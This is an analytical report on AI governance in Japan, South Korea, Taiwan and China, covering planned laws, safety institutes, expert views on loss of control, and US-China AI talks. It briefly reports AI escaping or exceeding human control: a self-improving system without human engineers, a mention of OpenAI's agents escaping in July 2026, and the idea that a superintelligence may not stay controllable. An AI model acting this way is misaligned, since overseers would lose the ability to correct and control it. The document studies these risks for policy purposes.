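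The outline keeps the promotional law and adds binding duties for a small group of companies. These companies provide AI capable enough to play a central part in a cyberattack or a terrorist attack, for example one using chemical or biological weapons, or to cause serious disruption by behaving unexpectedly. They would have to take safety measures and report serious harm. The government could demand information, recommend further measures and, if necessary, make those measures mandatory.

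The outline describes its penalties as "indirect". A provider would not be punished for neglecting safety, only for failing to report or for defying the government afterwards. That would solve the problem of companies that don't answer, but it is a weak deterrent against accidents that are over before officials can act. Foreign providers would be covered if enough people in Japan used their services, 日本時事新聞 reported, while a company that only builds another firm's model into its product would probably have lighter duties.

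The outline did not specify the size of the penalties or the level of capability at which the duties begin. One member had argued in October against relying on computing power alone, because developers will need less of it over time to reach the same capability.

The working group also heard from six AI companies. Anthropic's Japanese branch said voluntary efforts were insufficient and supported binding rules limited to frontier developers. Google warned against rigid rules and opposed any duties that apply before a model's release. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, worried that rules that did not reach foreign rivals would burden only domestic firms. The outline includes several of the companies' requests, including protection for trade secrets and consistency with foreign laws.

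On 27 November the government outlined the bill. It would require providers of advanced AI to take measures against cyberattacks, according to *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026), a Jiji Press news report. The government wants to finish the bill early and submit it to parliament.

The working group wants a bigger role for Japan's AI Safety Institute. Murakami, who runs it, told the expert panel in April that Japan must be able to measure AI using its own measures for each sector. She wants the institute to work with companies and help decide what is acceptable, while staying close enough to the auditors to inform their checks. This role makes sense for an advisory body, but it would be more awkward if the institute's tests began to decide which companies face legal duties, especially as the education ministry's document also lists Murakami as an executive of the insurance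 group Sompo.

In the panel's June discussion, members from industry spoke more about Japan's access to frontier AI than about its pace. Hiroaki Kitano of Sony raised the danger of a foreign embargo on AI. Ren Ito of Sakana AI recommended using models from several countries, so that no supplier would gain much by cutting Japan off. Japan buys much of its most capable AI abroad, so a slowdown in America is partly a supply concern.

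### The two Japanese alignment groups

ALIGN and the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative are much smaller than these government bodies and focus on a different problem, how to keep AI compatible with human interests once it is more capable than people. ALIGN has a voice in official discussions through Takahashi, who also directs a programme at the research institute RIKEN. The Japanese Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 ＡＩガバナンス検討会 構成員* (2026) lists Takahashi and Ema as members of an AI governance committee.

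Ryota Kanai, a neuroscientist associated with ALIGN, runs the company Araya and studies consciousness. In a 2017 essay, "We Need Conscious Robots", Kanai linked consciousness to the ability to imagine situations other than the present one, and argued that machines that can examine their own internal states could explain to people what they are doing. Many researchers would rather avoid building conscious machines, since such machines might be able to suffer. A machine's account of itself might also be wrong, just as people often give sincere but mistaken reasons for what they do.

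Yamakawa's initiative promotes the development of human-like general AI modelled on the structure of the whole brain, partly in the hope that people would find such a system easier to understand than an arbitrary design. But human history shows that a brain-like design does not guarantee good intentions.

Yamakawa also works on what he calls "post-singularity symbiosis". He thinks people may not be able to control a superintelligence indefinitely, so they should study now how humanity could survive and live well alongside one. Most safety research tries to prevent that loss of control. The two efforts are compatible, and planning for failure seems prudent, but regulators can do little with Yamakawa's work today. A law could more easily address the unexpected behaviour mentioned in the working group's outline.

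### South Korea's institutes and the grace period

The three South Korean state institutes have close ties to the ministries whose policies they study. KISDI and STEPI belong to a group of research institutes under the prime minister's office, and KISDI helped the science ministry prepare national AI ethics standards in 2020. SPRi, which surveys the software and AI industries, is attached to an agency of the same ministry. The ministry now writes and enforces the rules under the AI Basic Act. Because of these ties, Lee, Yoon and Kim Hyung-chul are better sources on how the Act should work than on whether South Korea should have it.

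Kim Myung-joo runs South Korea's AI Safety Institute, which is part of a state electronics laboratory. When the institute opened in November 2024, he described it as a partner that would help companies reduce risks, and stressed that it was not a regulator. Companies may be more willing to show their models to a partner, but the institute will need the ministry's help with any that refuse.

Seoul National University's AI Policy Initiative, led by the law professor Yong Lim, is less closely tied to the government, though people move between the two. Haksoo Ko, who helped found the initiative, later chaired South Korea's data protection authority from 2022 to 2025.

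Much of the argument about the Act concerns its grace period. Yoo (2026), in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*, reports that the government will hold off on investigations and fines for at least a year and has set up a support desk for companies. The Act's duties already apply. AlgeriaTech emphasises that the ministry can still inspect companies, order corrections and suspend dangerous services, whereas Chambers expects investigations only in exceptional cases. Both can be right, since AlgeriaTech is describing the ministry's powers and Chambers is describing how the ministry plans to use them.

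IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published a harsher reading before the Act took effect, accusing the government of neutralising the law by delaying its consequences and narrowing its reach. It cited official documents that promised an effect "identical to a regulatory moratorium". A fine of 30 million won (roughly 20,000 US dollars) is trivial for a frontier developer, so an order to suspend a service would be a far greater threat.

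Start-ups, by contrast, found the wording vague and feared that compliance would hold them back, according to Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026). Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026) reported in July that industry still did not know what counted as high-impact AI. 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reports that Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, made the same criticism in November and added that the Act offers too little redress when an AI system acts by itself and causes an accident.

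Civil-society groups, including the human rights lawyers' association Minbyun, have gone further in their criticism on redress. They object that the Act mainly protects "users", a term that covers the hospitals, banks and employers that deploy AI, and does much less for the patients, borrowers and job applicants whom the systems are used to assess. Labels and risk plans do little for someone wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm. The groups also wanted outright bans on the most dangerous uses.

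The government replies that companies need time to adapt and that it will keep improving the law. Amendments in force since 21 July added support for people who have difficulty using AI. On 6 November the national AI strategy committee decided to amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, according to 김 (2026), *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*. The committee also plans a separate law for defence and security, which the Basic Act does not cover. This response addresses the start-ups' objections better than Minbyun's, because help with using AI gives no remedy to people harmed by someone else's system.

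### Taiwan: public participation, chips and defence

Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, argues that ordinary people should help write the rules for AI. The ministry tried this in 2024, when fraudulent online advertisements, many with deepfakes of celebrities, were spreading in Taiwan. It sent text messages to randomly chosen citizens and invited 447 of them to an online assembly. They discussed the problem in small video groups and backed measures such as making platforms share liability for losses from fraudulent advertisements. That July, parliament passed an anti-fraud law that imposed duties on advertising platforms.

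The case shows that randomly chosen citizens can give useful advice on a technical subject within months. But scam advertisements were an easy test, because almost nobody defends them and most participants had probably seen some. An assembly on how to test frontier models would depend much more on the experts briefing it, whose choice of material could steer the result. Tang, who also signed the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, extends the case for participation beyond everyday harms.

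Taiwan's security researchers focus more on hardware. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, so American limits on sales to China depend partly on how Taiwan enforces its own export rules. DSET, which began with support from the National Science and Technology Council, studies semiconductor supply chains, export controls and drones under Chang, while Huang's programme covers AI and democratic institutions. The defence ministry funds the Institute for National Defense and Security Research, where Tzeng's division works on cyberattacks, disinformation and simulated conflict. The division therefore studies AI mainly as something China's armed forces might use against Taiwan.

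The September proposals to slow frontier AI therefore raise different concerns in Taiwan. Dario Amodei's plan included stricter chip controls, which could reduce Taiwanese manufacturers' sales but also slow China's military use of AI. A slowdown by American companies but not by China would endanger Taiwan in a way that it would not endanger Japan or India. The AI Basic Act barely addresses these issues. Its principles concern the safety and fairness of AI within Taiwan, while the decisions that worry the defence researchers fall under export and security law.

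## China: state-linked experts, binding rules and human control of AI

China enforces binding rules on AI, and several of its most influential experts warn publicly that people could lose control of the technology. The rules have so far done little about that danger, because they mainly govern what AI services show to the public. Nearly all the experts work for universities, laboratories and institutes that the state runs or funds.

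As in the earlier tables, posts without confirmation for 2026 appear as they stood in 2025.

| Body | Person | Post | Start | Last confirmed | Tie to the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), Tsinghua University | Xue Lan | Dean | — | March 2026 | State university; Xue also chairs a national expert committee on AI governance |
| Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), Tsinghua University | Fu Ying | Founding chair | 2018 | Not confirmed for 2026 | State university; Fu is a former vice foreign minister |
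| CISS | Da Wei | Director | — | Not confirmed for 2026 | State university |
| CISS | Xiao Qian | Deputy director | — | June 2026 | State university |
| College of AI, Tsinghua University | Andrew Yao | Dean | 2024 | Not confirmed for 2026 | State university |
| Concordia AI, Beijing | Brian Tse | Founder and chief executive | 2020 | July 2026 | No formal tie |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Zeng Yi | Dean | 2024 | March 2026 | Serves the Beijing municipality; Zeng also sits on a national AI governance committee |
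| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Zhou Bowen | Director | 2024 | Not confirmed for 2026 | State-affiliated laboratory |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Yu Xiaohui | President | — | Not confirmed for 2026 | Belongs to the industry ministry |
| CAICT | Wei Kai | Head of AI research | — | Not confirmed for 2026 | Belongs to the industry ministry |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Huang Tiejun | Chair | — | Not confirmed for 2026 | Government-backed research centre |
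| BAAI | Wang Zhongyuan | President | 2024 | Not confirmed for 2026 | Government-backed research centre |

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes Fu as the leader of CISS, but Da was its director in 2025. Xiao often writes for CISS on AI. Xue's influence probably comes more from his advisory work than from his post at I-AIIG. *Xue Lan on AI Governance*, published in Pekingnology, a newsletter that translates Chinese policy writing, lists him as chair of the National Expert Committee on AI Governance. He also joined a discussion of advanced AI that Senator Bernie Sanders convened on Capitol Hill in May 2026.

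### Xue Lan's case for human control

At the end of July 2026, People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, published an interview with Xue, which Pekingnology translated. Xue sorted the risks of AI into three kinds: misuse, loss of human control, and disruption to society as AI spreads. He called loss of control the most concerning. He thought misuse and loss of control had already begun to emerge, while disruption was only starting because society had not yet adopted AI on a large scale.

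Xue argues that society once had decades, or even a century, to absorb a new technology, but that one can now arrive "like a tsunami". Lawmakers have to be careful, so they tend to fall behind, and experience with older problems is a poor guide to new ones. He concludes that governments have to prepare in advance. His main example is an AI system that keeps improving itself without human engineers. Nobody could know how capable it would become, and he said this stage "must be avoided".

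The argument doesn't depend on AI having bad intentions. If nobody can predict a system's final capability, a safety test on an earlier version reveals little about the later one. But Xue did not explain how much human involvement would be enough. An engineer who approved every change without understanding it would be involved but have little control. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are another difficulty because a developer cannot recall them once a danger appears. Concordia AI pointed out in September 2026 that China is releasing its best models with open weights.

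Xue brought up the idea of a pause, saying that more people in the industry were asking about one. When the interviewer asked whether a pause could work, he replied with the warning about self-improvement and neither endorsed nor rejected the idea.

Ranking loss of control first was politically safe for him. In 2019 Fu led work on a set of AI principles that included controllability. In 2021 an advisory body to the science ministry, chaired by Xue, published ethical norms that called for AI to remain under human control at all times. Chinese officials who use the phrase today are repeating language these experts helped establish.

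Some of Xue's colleagues are blunter. Yao, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Zeng signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI and has briefed the UN Security Council on the subject. According to WIC (2026), he now leads work on a report about frontier AI risks for the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led organisation.

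A May 2026 essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, also warned that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. AI Safety in China summarises the essay in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

### How urgent the risk is

In a 2024 paper, Zhou Bowen and three colleagues set out the "AI-45° Law", which holds that AI capability and safety should rise in step, along a 45-degree line on a graph of the two. Zhou accepts short departures from the line. If AI stays below it for long, with safety lagging behind capability, it becomes dangerous. If AI stays far above it, safety work is holding back useful development. He thinks AI is currently below the line.

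The "law" is a recommendation, since nothing forces developers to follow the line. It is also hard to apply because capability and safety have no common unit, so the angle depends on the scales one chooses. The paper's red lines, which no system should cross, and yellow lines, which give early warning, are more practical. In 2025 Zhou's laboratory and Concordia AI included them in a framework for managing the risks of frontier models.

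CAICT is less alarmed. In a 2025 report, it accepted loss of control as a risk but ranked it medium to low in priority. This need not contradict Xue, since the worst danger can still seem too distant to be the top priority. CAICT belongs to a ministry that promotes industry, and its ranking may be a better guide than Xue's to where officials were putting their effort that year. The report predates the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026, and Concordia AI reported in its newsletter in September that China's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks.

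Brian Tse argued in an August 2025 essay for TIME that China takes AI safety seriously and that the United States should too. He cited compulsory safety assessments before release, rapid growth in technical standards and in research papers on frontier safety, and the removal of more than 3,500 AI products that broke the rules. The research papers are his strongest evidence. The removals show that the regulator is willing to enforce its rules, but they came from a campaign against problems such as unregistered services and apps that fake nude pictures, not the dangers that worry Xue.

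In August 2026 Tse's own organisation, Concordia AI, reported that its risk indices for frontier models had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Tse had told Sixth Tone in July that he was hearing more discussion in China of cybersecurity and protecting critical infrastructure. Risk can rise despite serious effort if the models improve faster than the safeguards.

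### A network in place of an institute

In February 2025 several of these experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, at a side event of the Paris AI summit. Xue's institute and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute hosted the launch. According to Singer and colleagues, the association connects existing bodies, including Tsinghua, BAAI, CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. A more surprising member, an industrial research centre under the same ministry as CAICT, had done little work on AI and may be there to represent development interests.

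The association has no clear single leader. Singer and colleagues identify Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng as the notable figures involved in building it, although its website does not mention Fu. Its telephone number and address are at Tsinghua. Its leaders say it has the government's support, which Singer and colleagues find credible, but the exact relationship is unclear.

During 2024 several groups in Beijing and Shanghai appeared to be competing to become China's institute, and some put up websites that already claimed the role. In June, Zeng announced his own "Chinese AI Safety Network". The government avoided choosing between the main candidates by bringing them together in a network.

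Britain's institute tests frontier models with its own staff, so one organisation is responsible for the results. In China the association's members run the tests, and Singer and colleagues found the quality of some of this work unclear. The association has no obvious way to resolve conflicting conclusions from two members about the same model. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* noted that the association lacked dedicated staff, its own budget and a website in Chinese.

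The lack of a Chinese website suggests that the association's main audience was abroad. According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*, the association describes its task as representing China in dialogue with similar bodies around the world. It may be doing more now. I-AIIG reports that at a 2026 workshop with more than 70 participants, the association planned further research on testing frontier models and work on safety standards. Neither would give it power over a developer, but standards can become compulsory in China if a regulator adopts them.

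### What the binding rules cover

China has regulated AI one application at a time, with rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021, deepfakes in 2022 and generative AI in 2023. The generative AI rules require providers to assess the safety of their services. Singer and colleagues explain that this is mainly to prevent politically sensitive output. The final version was milder than the draft and gave development and safety equal weight, when the government wanted to revive growth after the pandemic lockdowns.

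These rules apply to services offered to the public in China and exempt AI that a company develops but does not offer to the public. They would therefore not cover a system that improved itself inside a laboratory, which is the case Xue wants to avoid. Other Chinese laws would apply if the system broke into somebody else's computers, but only after the damage was done.

Xue rightly cites the revised Cybersecurity Law as evidence that China has brought AI into its legal framework, though AI Safety in China points out that the law's new clause on AI introduces no new legal requirements. The regulator has mostly relied on guidance. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes how the regulator has kept its influence through regular updates to a safety framework written by a standards committee, without rushing to issue more binding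 rules. The committee released the third version in September 2026.

One example is OpenClaw, an AI agent that people install on their own computers. After a security warning about it spread widely on WeChat, China's cyber emergency centre wrote separate guidance for users, companies, cloud providers and developers, according to AI Safety in China. The standards committee drafted a guide to using the agent, from installation to removal. Like voluntary guidelines elsewhere, such guidance is quick to write, but there may be no penalty for ignoring it.

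Critics say that much of what China calls AI safety is censorship. Besides the political test questions described earlier, Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety* points to rules on labelling training data that help keep politically sensitive material out of models' answers. The criticism fairly describes the binding rules. A model can pass such tests and still help someone make a weapon, and a company that spends its compliance budget on political questions has less to spend on other dangers.

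This criticism is less fair to the experts and their laboratories. Singer and colleagues report that some of the association's members also test whether models give advice on making dangerous chemicals, and Chinese scientists have built a public benchmark that covers biological, nuclear and cyber threats. China already makes companies submit models for testing, so it could add these subjects more easily than a state that would first have to create that obligation. It may not do so, and none of the experts in the table can comfortably campaign for fewer political questions in the test.

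### The drafts of an AI law

In 2023 China's cabinet planned to send a general AI law to the legislature, and scholars began to publish their own drafts. They disagreed about how much permission developers should need. The first draft, from a group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, proposed a list of risky AI products and services that companies could develop or offer only with a permit. The permit requirement could apply to a dangerous system before its release, but only if officials had already listed it.

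Zhang Linghan, a law professor who has served on a UN advisory body on AI, led a group that published another draft in 2024. The draft relies more on duties than on permits, with stricter duties for "critical" AI. In the English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Article 9 requires developers and providers to assess and explain safety risks and to set up human supervision and audits. Because it names developers as well as providers, it could also apply before release. The article would turn Xue's principle into a duty, but the phrase "in accordance with law" leaves other rules to determine how much supervision is enough. Chen Kun's group in Nanjing added a draft in April 2026, and Concordia AI covered new expert drafts that October.

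The government has become less interested in a single law. Its 2025 plan replaced the bill with a vaguer promise of legislation for the healthy development of AI, and some Chinese experts argue that conditions are not yet right for a single law. Zhang has defended the change despite her own draft. In essays described by AI Safety in China, she argues that the approach is evolving rather than stalling, and that lawmakers can add AI to existing statutes, for example by revising the road traffic law to cover assisted driving.

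Zhang's method works well where an existing field of law already covers the harm. Traffic lawmakers know about drivers, insurance and accidents, and would probably write better rules for assisted driving than people drafting a general AI law. No existing field covers a general-purpose model still in development, so amending existing laws could leave out the systems that worry Xue and Yao most. A short law limited to frontier developers would fill that gap, and a general law could come later.

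The drafts show what Chinese scholars want, but they are weak evidence of what the government will do. Geopolitechs judged that many academic debates about AI governance seemed to have little influence on policymaking.

### From expert talks to official talks

Chinese experts may have more influence on diplomacy. Since October 2019, CISS and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, have run a track-two dialogue on AI and security (unofficial talks between experts, often including former officials). Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, count 14 rounds. The two sides have also published three reports on terminology, which are useful because even a basic word like *anquan* has two English meanings.

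The Chinese and US governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The head of the foreign ministry's North America department chaired for China, and officials from the State Department and the White House chaired for the United States. Geopolitechs summed up the result as very limited consensus and no agreement. That November, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. Formal talks on AI risks then stopped until 2026, but the experts kept meeting.

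Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume an official dialogue. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, wanted to use it to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups. Xiao had published her own list of topics days earlier. She thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and proposed exchanges on how to test models, joint or parallel exercises, shared terms and a channel for reporting AI incidents. She wanted the channel partly because a government might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.

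Trump and Xi agreed on such a channel at their next summit, in Washington in September, though Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. According to the White House, the two sides had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term, but the Chinese text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still used the term AI. Xiao's list had also included exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release, and in November Bessent said he expected the two sides to do this (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

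The overlap does not prove that CISS shaped the agenda, because Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai had also proposed incident reporting, and hotlines between rival powers date from the Cold War. More likely, the experts had worked out proposals that both governments could use when their leaders wanted an agreement.

Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS, had suggested extending the nuclear principle to other strategic weapons. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed on a broader principle, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's call for AI to remain under human control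 but does not mention military decisions, so that part rests on Bessent's description until Beijing confirms it.

Many Americans doubt that these talks can achieve much. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, predicted that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and recommended a narrow dialogue and maximum pressure through export controls. Xiao also wants a narrow dialogue, but she argues that treating AI as a contest makes safety cooperation politically difficult. Cai adds that China would not accept risk assessments or technology reviews defined by the United States alone. An exchange of testing methods could satisfy all three, since neither country would have to let the other inspect its models. But without inspections, neither could be sure that the other was using the methods on its most capable systems.
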